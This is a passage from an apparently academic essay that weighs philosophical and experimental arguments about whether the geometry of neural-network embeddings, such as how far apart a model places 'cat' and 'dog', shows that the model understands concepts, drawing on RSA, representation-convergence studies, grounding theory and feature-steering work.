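In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), Fodor and Lepore object that Churchland's account presupposes the sameness of meaning it was supposed to explain. The account explains what it is for two concepts to be close within one space, but people and networks each have their own space. To say that your concept "dog" has the same position as mine, we would have to know that our spaces have the same dimensions. Fodor and Lepore argue that these must be dimensions of meaning, so we would have to know whether a dimension of yours means the same as one of mine.

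The Qwen and InternVL models described earlier, for example, have different numbers of dimensions, so nobody can compare their cat embeddings number by number. Even two networks of equal size usually end up with different axes if they start training from different random values.

A related worry is holism, the thesis that the meaning of each thought depends on the meaning of all the others. Block (1996), in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, points out that two people would then almost never have thoughts with the same content, which would make general laws in psychology virtually impossible. It would also be hard to describe changing one's mind. Rejecting a sentence changes what a person infers from it, which on this account changes its meaning, so the sentence she now rejects would not mean what it meant when she accepted it.

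### Comparing distances instead of coordinates

Laakso and Cottrell accept that a state's relations to other states determine its meaning, but deny that this makes two spaces incomparable. They propose giving the same m inputs to both networks and computing the Euclidean distance between every pair of points in each, which yields two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances. They measure the networks' similarity by the correlation between the lists.

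Suppose a network with two units places "cat" at (0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0) and "car" at (0, 3), and a network with three units places them at (5, 5, 5), (5, 5, 7) and (5, 11, 5). The coordinates differ, but the cat–dog, cat–car and dog–car distances are 1, 3 and 3.16 in the first network and 2, 6 and 6.32 in the second, so their correlation is 1. Shifting, rotating, mirroring or uniformly enlarging either space doesn't change this correlation.

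To test the idea, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, using measurements of the light from each sample at different wavelengths. They encoded the inputs in four ways, which they compare to the sense organs of different species. The "real" encoding gave each of 12 measurements as a decimal, the "binary" encoding wrote each one as eight binary digits, and the "gaussian" encoding spread each one over five units. The "sequential" encoding gave only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, which worked because the list was sorted by colour.

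In the first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding, all with three hidden units (the units between input and output). The distances among hidden-unit patterns correlated above 0.87 for networks with the same encoding. Correlations between networks with different encodings were above 0.8 among the real, binary and gaussian encodings, and somewhat lower when one of the networks used the sequential encoding. The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. Those with three to ten had closely matching distances, with an average correlation of 0.934 for both the real and the sequential encodings.

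The second experiment is good evidence that networks of different sizes can arrive at the same geometry. They did not simply copy it from the inputs, since the hidden patterns correlated with the input patterns at only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one. The evidence about different "species" is weaker, because only the sequential encoding was really different. To Laakso and Cottrell's surprise, the real and gaussian inputs correlated with each other at nearly 1 before any training, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. In the second experiment, real and sequential networks correlated at only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training.

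All the networks also learned the same five labels, which could produce much of the agreement. Two networks would match perfectly if each mapped every red sample to one point, every yellow sample to another and so on, with all five points equally far apart. Every distance within each network would then be either zero or one fixed value.

In this arrangement, the five colours could be exchanged among the five points in any of 120 ways without changing the distances between the points, so the distances alone cannot determine which point stands for red. Laakso and Cottrell know which one does because they label each point with the input that produced it, and the connection to red things comes from that input. Real geometries are less regular, and there may be only one way to match two of them, but even a unique match would establish only that the two structures correspond. Laakso and Cottrell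 explain how to compare two systems, but not why having the same distances should make a state about red, or about anything else.

### Similarity and sameness of meaning

In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore further object that a theory of meaning needs sameness of meaning, and that similarity, even when measured well, cannot replace it. If Nixon is comatose on his deathbed, his state is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is still false.

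Similarity also causes problems when words combine. People can work out the meaning of a new phrase from its parts only if a word like "brown" contributes the same meaning to "brown dog" and "brown cat". Similarity does not carry over from one phrase to another in this way. "Cat" is similar in meaning to part of "the leopard is on the mat", because both animals are felines, and part of that sentence is similar to part of "the explosion caused a lot of damage", because leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But "cat" is not similar to any part of the sentence about the explosion.

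Fodor and Lepore attribute these failures to the fact that any two things are similar in some respect, and it can matter which respect that is. An imitation diamond closely resembles a diamond, but someone who wants a diamond will still refuse it. This is a fair criticism of using a single number, such as cosine distance, to measure how far apart two concepts are, because the number combines all the respects in which they can be compared. It is a weaker criticism of the space as a whole, where one direction could represent being feline and another being dangerous.

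The objection about truth is harder to answer. A concept has to determine what falls under it, and distances alone don't do this because they come in degrees. A defender of the geometric view could add boundaries, as Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces does by treating concepts as regions. But the boundary around "dead" would have to exclude the comatose patient, however close he is to the dead in the space, and his distances to other points don't determine where that boundary should be.

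### The vector theory of concepts

Piantadosi and colleagues revived the geometric view with support from language models. They claim that vectors are the most promising format for human concepts because vectors can capture features of concepts that several rival theories each explain only in part. People accept "a robin is a bird" faster than "a goose is a bird", and the vector for "robin" can lie closer to "bird" than the vector for "goose" does. The difference between the vectors for "apple" and "apples" is about the same as between those for "car" and "cars", so adding and subtracting vectors can complete the analogy. Language models can also produce a plausible definition from a word's vector and handle categories invented for the occasion, such as presents for someone who has just published a book.

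The traditional complaint about vectors was that they cannot represent structured thoughts, such as which president was born in which state. Piantadosi and colleagues answer it with vector symbolic architectures, systems that carry out symbolic operations with arithmetic on vectors. Each symbol gets a random vector, and multiplying two vectors entry by entry binds the symbols together. Two facts fit into one vector:

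$$y = (v_{Virginia} \odot v_{Washington}) + (v_{Texas} \odot v_{Johnson})$$

Dividing y by Johnson's vector gives the vector for Texas plus a remainder that resembles no known symbol. If the vectors consist of 10,000 random entries of +1 or −1, the result has a cosine of about 0.71 with "Texas", while its cosine with any unrelated symbol is typically within 0.01 of zero. This proves that a vector space can support binding, but not that CLIP or any other trained model does something equivalent. Because the vectors in such a system are random, almost every pair of symbols is at right angles from the start, so a clear separation between "cat" and "dog" would carry no information about cats or dogs.

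Piantadosi and colleagues hold that a vector gets its meaning from its role in a larger computation, not from distances alone. That computation includes distances and angles, but also the operations that the system performs on the vectors. Philosophers call this view conceptual role semantics. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, had already used it to argue that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning. They add that one cannot tell what a model means from its architecture, because conceptual role is a matter of how its internal states relate to one another.

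Fractions show how a symbol's role can give it meaning. A computer without built-in fractions can store a/b as the pair (a, b) and add pairs by the rule (a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd), so (1, 2) + (1, 3) gives (5, 6). Only the rules for adding and multiplying make the first number the numerator. Distances between the pairs would be a misleading guide to their meaning. As points in a plane, (1, 2) and (2, 4) are 2.24 apart although both stand for one half, while (1, 2) and (1, 3) are only 1 apart.

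This theory is stronger than Churchland's, but it offers less support for judging a model by its distances, because two systems with the same distances could perform different operations on their vectors. If vectors can encode any symbolic system, we also cannot tell which systems of vectors contain concepts from the fact that vectors can accommodate typicality, analogies and definitions. Piantadosi and colleagues concede that no current model covers the full range of human conceptual ability. They also say that nobody has yet reconciled the random vectors used for binding with the meaningful distances found in language models.

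### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Piantadosi and colleagues cite, as one sign of progress, the finding that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, judged the similarity of colours and musical pitches much as people do. Its judgements reproduced the colour circle, although it had learned only from text. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a general explanation, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, separately trained models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even if some learn from images and others from text.

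The main evidence was a count of shared neighbours. The researcher lists the k inputs closest to a given input in each of two models and calculates what share of the k neighbours appears on both lists. If a photograph and its caption have four of their ten nearest neighbours in common, the agreement is 0.4. Stronger models shared more neighbours, including when the models handled different media. But Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* that Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend when they compared the whole table of similarities. Churchland's view needs agreement across the whole table, because it ties a concept's content to all of its distances and not only to its closest neighbours.

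Two studies from 2026 challenged different parts of this evidence. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between neighbourhoods weakens substantially at scale and concluded that no shared model of reality exists. Gröger and colleagues found that models can seem to converge for irrelevant reasons, such as having more dimensions. When they corrected for this, convergence on global measures largely disappeared, but agreement between local neighbourhoods persisted.

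### Displacements across 44 models

Shang and colleagues looked for agreement in a different place. They compared displacements, the vectors that lead from one input to another, in 25 vision models and 19 language models. For each model, they reduced the embeddings to a common number of dimensions and rescaled them so that every direction had the same variance, a step called whitening. They then found the rotation or reflection that best aligned each pair of models on one set of inputs, and measured agreement on other inputs. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the aligned embeddings of input i in two models, the displacement similarity is

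$$\cos(a_i - a_j,\; b_i - b_j)$$

For comparison, they measured position similarity, $\cos(a_i, b_i)$. The samples were captioned photographs from Flickr30k. The concepts were ImageNet categories, each represented by its centroid.

| Models compared | Position, samples | Displacement, samples | Position, concepts | Displacement, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vision models | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
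| Two language models | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Vision and language | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Displacement similarity was close to zero for untrained networks, so the agreement must come from training. It does not depend on training with captions, since DINO, which was trained only on images, agreed with the language model Llama about as well as CLIP did (0.306 and 0.311). The agreement between media is still modest. A cosine of 0.91 corresponds to an angle of about 24 degrees and 0.49 to about 61 degrees, where 90 would mean no relation.

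Position similarity includes each model's average embedding, which cancels out of every displacement, so this difference may explain part of the gap between the two measures in the table. The figures for concepts may be higher than those for samples partly because averaging removes the peculiarities of single pictures, but the samples and concepts also came from different collections.

Shang and colleagues found a regular hierarchy within each model. The vector for a category such as "dog" had an average cosine of 0.72 with the vector for its parent category, such as "mammal". The difference between the two vectors was at right angles to the parent, so the "mammal" vector has no component along the direction that sets dogs apart. Sibling categories deviated from their parent in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.30. If a parent lies near the average of its children, some of this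 opposition would follow from arithmetic, because deviations from an average sum to zero. For four evenly spaced children, the cosine would be −0.33.

Whitening is the most important limitation for the question of separation. Suppose one model places cats and dogs very close together and another places them far apart. Whitening can remove this difference, so the two models could agree almost perfectly afterward even though their separation ratios were far apart before. The results therefore support the idea that models share directions between concepts, but they do not establish that models separate concepts by the same amount.

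### Analogies and held-out concepts

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that representations of images and text cannot fully converge because images and text contain different information. In a collection of captioned photographs, they found two pictures of small birds on branches whose captions had a cosine similarity of 0.97, while the pictures had a cosine similarity of −0.06. The two similarities differed by more than 0.4 for about 2% of pairs.

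They also calculated the typical difference between two models' cosines. It was 3.3 times as large between a vision model and a text model as between two text models, but the two text models were closely related, so this baseline is low. Between two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder, the difference was 10.9 times the baseline. On this measure, how a model was trained can matter more than whether it handles images or text.

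Gideoni and colleagues' analogy test gives a clearer contrast. They took 15,455 word analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", covering 746 concepts, and collected about five to ten pictures of each concept. A model passes on this example if queen − king + man gives a point that has "woman" among its ten nearest concepts. All the text models passed more than 75% of the time and all the vision models less than 45%, while guessing would succeed 1.3% of the time. Gideoni and colleagues attribute the gap to concepts that pictures capture badly, such as countries and cities. Photographs of Paris and London seldom show which country each city is the capital of, so the result reflects missing information at least as much as a poor grasp of what the pictures do show.

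Gideoni and colleagues also prove that if an analogy holds exactly in one space but not in the other, no linear map can match all the concepts in the first to those in the second. Real analogies hold only approximately, which limits what the theorem can rule out. In a space of 768 dimensions, a linear map can usually match 746 concepts to any targets, so the test is whether a map fitted to some concepts also works for others.

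Gideoni and colleagues ran this test by connecting a vision model to a language model and leaving a few concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, out of the captioned pictures used to train the connection. Both models had already learned these concepts separately. A small captioning system named them in only 1.2% of pictures, compared with 84.0% when the training included them. The figures for a larger system based on LLaVA, a generative vision-language model, were 21.5% and 87.3%. An answer counted only if it contained the word, so a description of a pizza as a large round pie with a crust was scored as a miss. But in another miss, the model mistook an umbrella for a kite.

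If the two geometries matched closely, aligning them on other concepts should have brought pizza pictures near the word "pizza". The failure is consistent with the modest agreement that Shang and colleagues measured between vision and language models. Gideoni and colleagues reject only a strong version of the hypothesis and consider partial convergence likely.

### What convergence would add to the case for understanding

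If models with different designs converged closely on the same geometry, that would largely answer the objection that positions in different systems cannot be compared. It would also make it unlikely that a model's geometry is an accident of its design. A defender of Churchland's view could then say that the shared distances reflect real relations among things in the world.

Shared training material could also explain the agreement. People chose what to photograph and what to write, and models trained on similar collections can acquire the same confusions. In the study by Mikriukov and colleagues, all six vision models separated cars, trucks and buses poorly, so models can agree without having drawn a distinction correctly. Shang and colleagues leave open whether the shared geometry resembles the way people organise concepts.

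Convergence would also not fill the gap in Laakso and Cottrell's reply. Shang and colleagues aligned their models using photographs that they had already paired with captions. The pairing identifies a point in one model and a point in another as both concerning dogs, and the geometry then shows how well the remaining relations agree.

A lack of convergence is not strong evidence against understanding either. When Shang and colleagues trained CLIP further on ImageNet's categories, the similarity between its displacements and those of the original CLIP fell from 1.0 to 0.72 in the deeper layers. The model's geometry changed while it was learning to sort objects, so it is hard to call the change a loss of concepts.

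The most direct evidence linking convergence to ability comes from Gideoni and colleagues, who built 37 versions of LLaVA with different vision models. Versions whose vision model shared more neighbours with the language model did better on tasks where such systems often fail, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. The correlation was close to zero on two sets of reasoning problems, so the pattern does not simply reflect better vision models. But this is only a correlation, and they have not yet shown that bringing the two geometries closer together reduces the failures.

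## The view that geometry alone cannot show understanding

Fodor and Lepore objected that the distances in two systems could match even if their representations had different meanings. More recent critics add experimental evidence that distances between embeddings are also an unreliable guide to what a network computes.

### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks on tasks simple enough to know exactly what each network had to compute. In the first experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones, and a small network had to report two features of it. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even:

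$$f_{easy} = A, \qquad f_{hard} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The other 27 inputs were irrelevant. After training, the network reported both features correctly for every new example in the test set.

The researchers then predicted the embeddings in the last hidden layer from each feature's value alone and calculated how much of the total variance each prediction captured. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. The output layer performs the same kind of linear classification for both, so the difference does not come from how the network uses the features afterward.

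These shares translate directly into separation ratios. If a feature is present in half of the inputs and explains a share v of the variance, the ratio in squared Euclidean distance is

$$R = 1 + \frac{2v}{1 - v}$$

The separation ratio is 3 for the easy feature and about 1.1 for the hard one. A researcher who judged the network by these ratios would conclude that it understood the easy feature well and the hard one barely at all.

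A plot of the embeddings would be just as misleading. The embeddings form two clean clusters by the easy feature along their first two principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and the hard feature has no visible effect. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, the network's outputs were still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components.

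The formula also holds for cosine distance. Taken at face value, the ratio of 1.012 that Ponde and colleagues found for hateful and other tweets corresponds to 0.6% of the variance, far less than the hard feature's 5%. The experiment therefore weakens the case for assuming that their language models could not distinguish the tweets, though it doesn't establish that they could.

### Why easy features dominate

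The order of learning partly explains this. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and that feature's share of the variance kept growing long afterward, especially while the network was improving on the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap between the two features' shares narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variance.

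A network can also encode a nonlinear feature in several dissimilar ways. The simplest example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is 1. In a network with two hidden units, one unit can detect whether at least one input is 1 and the other whether both are, or one can detect "only X" and the other "only Y".

| Input (X, Y) | XOR | "At least one", "both" | "Only X", "only Y" |
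|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Subtracting the second unit from the first gives the right answer in the first encoding, and adding the two units gives it in the second. In the first encoding, the two inputs with the answer 1 coincide, while the two with the answer 0 are 1.41 apart. In the second encoding, the reverse is true. Comparing the two sets of six distances as Laakso and Cottrell did gives a correlation of −0.79, although the two networks give the same answer to every input.

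To allow for such differences, Lampinen and colleagues repeated their analysis using the complete pattern of the relevant inputs instead of the hard feature's value. A large gap remained, but it disappeared when they also trained the network on the hard feature first.

Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the network was perfectly accurate on both. Part of this difference comes from how variance is calculated. With the same distance between centroids, a feature present in 10% of examples accounts for only 36% as much variance as one present in half.

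In experiments with artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes, the feature a network represented most strongly depended on the network's design. Ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which have extra connections that bypass some layers, represented shape most strongly, even though both kinds of network learned colour fastest and shape slowest. In pictures with three objects, the differences nearly vanished by the last hidden layer. Small networks trained with one common method, and with units randomly switched off during training, ended up representing the hard feature slightly more strongly. Such biases are widespread, but their size and direction vary too much for a single formula to correct them.

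### What the biases do to comparisons between networks

Laakso and Cottrell's method of correlating two systems' distances is now a standard tool in neuroscience, where it is called representational similarity analysis (RSA). Lampinen and colleagues used it to compare a network trained on both the easy and the hard feature with networks trained on only one. The network trained on both appeared very similar to the easy-only network and very different from the hard-only network. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. Cosine distance gave qualitatively similar results.

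The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is meant to explain why models agree. Lampinen and colleagues suggest an explanation that gives the models less credit. Different systems may agree mainly on the easiest features, which dominate every system's geometry whether or not they matter most to what it computes.

They still consider the analysis of embeddings useful. The clusters in the first experiment reflected a feature that the network did compute, and the network trained on both features resembled the easy-only network because the two shared a computation. The strength of a feature also affected later learning. When both features were good and equally accurate predictors of a label, new classifiers trained on the embeddings relied more on the easy feature. A poorly separated concept may therefore be less likely to influence what a system learns next, even if the system can identify it perfectly.

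This argument most weakens the inference from missing separation to missing understanding, because a network can compute a feature without error even when that feature barely affects the distances between representations. Separation is still some evidence of understanding. A clear cluster was a sign that the network had learned the easy feature, but the size of the gap did not indicate how well it had learned either feature.

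### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption goes much further, because it completely hides the relation between a system's internal states and their content. Ordinary encryption lets a company store data it cannot read, and homomorphic encryption also lets the company compute on that data. The owner encrypts some numbers, the company computes on the encrypted numbers, and the owner decrypts the result, which is the same as if the company had worked on the originals.

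In 2010, van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues published a version that uses only whole numbers. The owner picks a secret odd number p, the key. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, the owner picks a random number q and a small random number r and calculates

$$c = pq + 2r + m$$

With the key 101, q = 7 and r = 3, a 1 becomes 714. With q = 2 and r = 1, a 1 becomes 205. With q = 4 and r = 2, a 0 becomes 408. To decrypt a number, the owner divides it by 101 and looks at the remainder, which is odd for a 1 and even for a 0. The remainders here are 7, 3 and 4.

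Someone without the key can now add the bits. 714 + 408 is 1,122, which leaves a remainder of 11 and decrypts to 1. 714 + 205 is 919, which leaves 10 and decrypts to 0, the correct result because 1 + 1 is even. Multiplication also works: 714 × 408 is 291,312, which leaves 28 and decrypts to 0. Adding and multiplying bits is enough to build any digital computation. The remainders grow with each step and would eventually exceed the key, so full schemes include a procedure that shrinks them. Real keys are also far longer than three digits.

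The hard feature in the experiment above is a sum of four bits, so a system could compute it by adding four encrypted numbers. A researcher without the key would find no clusters. In the example, 205 and 714 both stand for 1, but each is closer to 408, which stands for 0, than to the other. The distances depend mostly on the random multiples of the key, so the separation ratio is about 1, and a simple probe would fail too. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a system can compute systematically without representing its features in any straightforward format. The same holds for combinations of concepts, because the structure of an encrypted description is visible only after the right decoding.

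This refutes only the claim that separation is necessary for using a concept. It gives little evidence about how likely a trained model is to work this way. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that such practical constraints push brains and machine-learning systems toward simpler, more similar formats.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) provides mathematical support for this reply. It shows that two linear networks, each with two layers, can compute the same function with dissimilar representations, or different functions with similar ones. However, networks that have to withstand random disturbances of their weights must use representations specific to their task.

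For example, suppose a network with one hidden unit multiplies its input by a and then by b, with ab = 1. The values a = 1 and b = 1 give the same output as a = 10 and b = 0.1, but the hidden embeddings are ten times as far apart in the second case. If both weights fluctuate slightly, the variance of the output is proportional to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. A network that had to be robust to these fluctuations would therefore settle near the first solution, and the distances between its embeddings would no longer be arbitrary. The proof by Braun and colleagues covers linear networks, and they offer simulations for nonlinear ones.

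Contrastive models such as CLIP compare an image with a caption by the cosine between their embeddings, so their output cannot be encrypted in the way described. For cat pictures to score higher than dog pictures with the caption "a cat", the two groups must differ along the direction of that caption's embedding. This difference can be small compared with the total spread, as with the hard feature, and the constraint does not apply to CLIP's earlier layers.

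### Matching distances produced by different features

The arguments so far mostly concern concepts that a network has but does not visibly separate. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) examines the opposite problem, in which two systems have matching distances between their representations but respond to different things.

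In their simplest simulation, Dujmović and colleagues describe each object by two measurements and compare two systems. Similarity depends on the straight-line distance between objects in the first system, and only on the angle between them from the origin in the second. Birds and bicycles, which cluster around (1, 8) and (8, 1), differ in both distance and angle, so the systems' patterns of similarity are highly correlated. Dogs and airplanes cluster around (1, 1) and (8, 8). The centres of these clusters are just as far apart, 9.9 units, but lie in the same direction, so angle does not separate the two groups and the correlation is low. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading agreement in the first case a mimic effect, and the change in correlation from one set of objects to the other a modulation effect.

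They then produced the mimic effect in image classifiers. They trained one network on ordinary pictures from ten categories, including cats and dogs, and measured how far apart it placed the categories. For other networks, they added a single pixel to every picture, in a location that depended only on the category. These networks classified pictures perfectly with the pixel but performed near chance without it, so they had learned nothing useful about the animals and objects.

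In one version, the researchers chose the ten pixel locations so that the distances between them resembled the distances between categories in the ordinary network. On pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was almost as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the locations were unrelated or reversed. The researchers found the same effect with a small patch when they compared networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain region involved in recognising objects. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained on natural photographs did.

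The last simulation partly addresses the objection that real pictures are unlikely to contain a confound arranged so conveniently. The researchers placed the pixels according to the natural grouping of the categories, without fitting the locations to any brain data. Pixels for living things were closer to one another than to those for inanimate objects, and pixels for faces were near one another. The resulting networks matched human brain activity as well as an ordinarily trained network did, while random locations produced a lower score. Real confounds could easily follow the same grouping, since cats and dogs resemble each other in colour and texture more than either resembles a ship.

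This argument weakens the inference from separation to understanding. A network that relies on the pixel must separate cats from dogs to classify them, and it can even place them at realistic distances from ships, but it has not learned what a cat looks like. The study does not show that published results contain such confounds, and Dujmović and colleagues say that their results are "not an indictment of RSA per se". They recommend testing systems on more varied pictures and running controlled experiments that change one property at a time.

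A follower of Churchland could reply that systems with the same geometry have the same representations by definition, whatever features produced them. But the geometry in these simulations changed once the pixels were removed. To avoid attributing a monkey's concepts to the network that relied on those pixels, the follower would have to require the geometries to match across a wide range of inputs, not just in the distances between a few categories in one collection of photographs.

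The philosopher Adina Roskies is more optimistic about the method. In *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging* (2021), she argues that RSA gives researchers insight into the structure of representations in the brain, though only through "proxy vehicles", measured patterns that stand in for the brain states that carry the content. This limitation matters less for artificial networks, because researchers can read the embeddings directly, but they still have to establish what the embeddings represent. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) argue in *Meaning from matching* that a structural match between internal states and the world can carry information about the world, provided that some mechanism exploits the match. They think RSA can detect such matches but cannot fully characterise the mechanism.

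### The grounding objection

The distances between a model's internal states relate those states only to one another. According to the grounding objection, such relations cannot make a state represent cats, however well they are arranged. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem with the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unfamiliar symbols and never to the things they stand for.

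*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that replacing symbols with vectors doesn't solve the problem of connecting representations to the world. The paper distinguishes five meanings of "grounding". A representation of "dog" may be connected to sights and sounds of dogs stored in the same system, to other words such as "pet", to facts in a database, or to a conversation partner's use of the word. These four all connect one representation to another, and only the fifth, referential grounding, connects the representation to actual dogs.

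A match between a model's geometry and the structure of the world does not supply this connection by itself, because such matches are too easy to find. The three points in the earlier example, with distances of 1, 3 and 3.16, fit a cat, a dog and a car, but they fit three towns that many kilometres apart equally well, so the distances alone do not determine what the points represent. More complicated structures have fewer matches, but Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a long line of philosophical work, beginning with Newman in 1928, which concludes that a structural match is not enough. They allow that it can contribute to grounding alongside other factors.

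If the objection is right, separating "cat" from "dog" is never enough for understanding in any sense that requires a model's states to be about cats and dogs. The objection does not make a lack of separation any more informative about understanding, because overlapping embeddings could be connected to real animals just as well as embeddings that lie far apart. It also does not count against a model's ability to discriminate, since a system can sort cat pictures from dog pictures whether or not its states have meaning of their own.

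### Whether training on images supplies grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding, even though multimodal models seem to be grounded by the cats that cause the patterns of light cameras record and image encoders process. Connecting the embedding of the word "cat" to the embeddings of cat pictures only connects vectors to other vectors, which doesn't explain how the picture embeddings come to be about cats.

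Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. A model trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds would have far richer links between words and sensory data than any existing system. But like a language model, it would still be trained to predict the next item in data that people produced through their own contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that such recordings contain much more information about the world than text does, and that a photograph may give more direct access to a property like shape, but they treat these as differences of degree.

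In their account, a state represents something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about the thing through some causal chain, which can run through other people, as when someone who has never seen uranium talks about it. It must also have a history of learning or selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. That function creates a standard of correctness, without which the state could not misrepresent anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some text-only language models meet both conditions. One of their examples is training with human feedback, in which people rate answers partly for truthfulness, so success depends on how the world is.

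CLIP clearly meets the causal condition, but its training history is harder to assess. The training rewards only matching pictures with their original captions. On a strict reading, the function of CLIP's embeddings is therefore to reproduce those pairings, which would not make the embeddings about cats. On a more generous reading, they could be about cats, because people usually write "cat" under pictures of cats, so a model matches pictures with captions largely by responding to cats. The case for aboutness is stronger for generative vision-language models if their training included human ratings of whether their answers were true of the picture.

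Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the only relevant kind, but maintains that the grounding problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that internal states can be grounded, and think grounding is probably not sufficient for understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions whether referential grounding is even necessary for good performance. Anyone who uses it to explain why language models succeed would, on this view, have to show that they could not succeed equally well without it.

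## The view that separation counts only if the model uses it

An intermediate view holds that the distance between a model's embeddings of cats and dogs is evidence that it has the two concepts only if two conditions hold. Researchers must be able to read the concept from the embeddings, and changing the embeddings along the difference between cats and dogs must change the model's behaviour as expected.

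### One feature for many appearances

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, assume that understanding something means grasping how its aspects are connected. They distinguish understanding of concepts, facts and principles. In their view, a model understands a concept when one internal feature unites the many ways in which a thing can appear. For example, the phrase "San Francisco's most famous landmark", a French sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge and a photograph of the bridge have almost nothing in common as inputs, but a model that understands the concept responds to all three with the same feature.

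A feature in this sense is a direction in the embedding space, and an input expresses it more strongly the further its embedding extends in that direction. Inputs with similar features cluster together, so cat pictures, which score high on features such as furriness and pointed ears, end up in the same region. The distance between the cat and dog regions is therefore a by-product of the features, and the tests apply to the features themselves.

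Beckmann and Queloz also argue that a language model learns a distinction only if it helps to predict the next word. If the same held for multimodal models, they would use any separation found in them. But this follows only if a single training objective shaped the whole system. Many generative vision-language models use an image encoder already trained for another purpose, so the encoder may separate things in ways that don't affect the language model's answers.

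### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to identify millions of features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz use one of them, the Golden Gate Bridge feature, to explain what it takes for a feature to resemble a concept.

The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge, such as "the colored bridge in SF", in several languages, and to pictures of it. A feature for bridges in general would have done the same, so Templeton and colleagues also tested whether it was specific. It responded most strongly only when the input involved the Golden Gate Bridge, although similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks could activate it weakly. Together, these results show separation along one direction, but they leave open whether the model uses it.

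To test whether the feature affects the model's output, the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum. Before the change, Claude answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was an artificial intelligence without one. Afterwards, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge," and described its orange colour and towers. This shows that the feature can affect what the model writes about the bridge, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on the feature in ordinary conversation. A more direct test of that would be to suppress the feature and check whether the model could still answer questions about the bridge.

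Finally, anyone who has a concept can misapply it. Beckmann and Queloz say the standard for correct use could come from other people's judgement or from a function that the feature acquired in training, as in Coelho Mollo and Millière's account. Claude's claim to be a bridge is wrong by either standard, but the researchers forced the mistake by intervening on the feature. An example would be more convincing if, without any intervention, the feature responded strongly to a different bridge and the model then called that bridge the Golden Gate.

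All of this also depends on whether the sparse autoencoder has found a real feature. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that researchers still debate this, because such features can fail on new kinds of data, split one concept into several or reflect statistical artefacts.

### The objection that steering creates unnatural states

Ordinary inputs don't raise a feature to ten times its maximum. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) mentions experiments that multiplied features by as much as 15, and finds that many kinds of intervention produce states outside a network's normal range. The network's response to such a state may reveal little about how it normally works.

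Even a moderate change to an embedding can mislead researchers. Suppose two of the numbers in an embedding are (1, 0) for every cat picture and (−1, 0) for every dog picture. Later layers ignore the first number. They would answer "cat" if the second were positive, but no picture makes it positive, so the network normally relies on other numbers to recognise cats. A researcher takes a dog picture and replaces its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with that of a cat picture. The two numbers become (0, 1), and the network answers "cat". The researcher could wrongly conclude that the network normally uses the diagonal direction to recognise cats.

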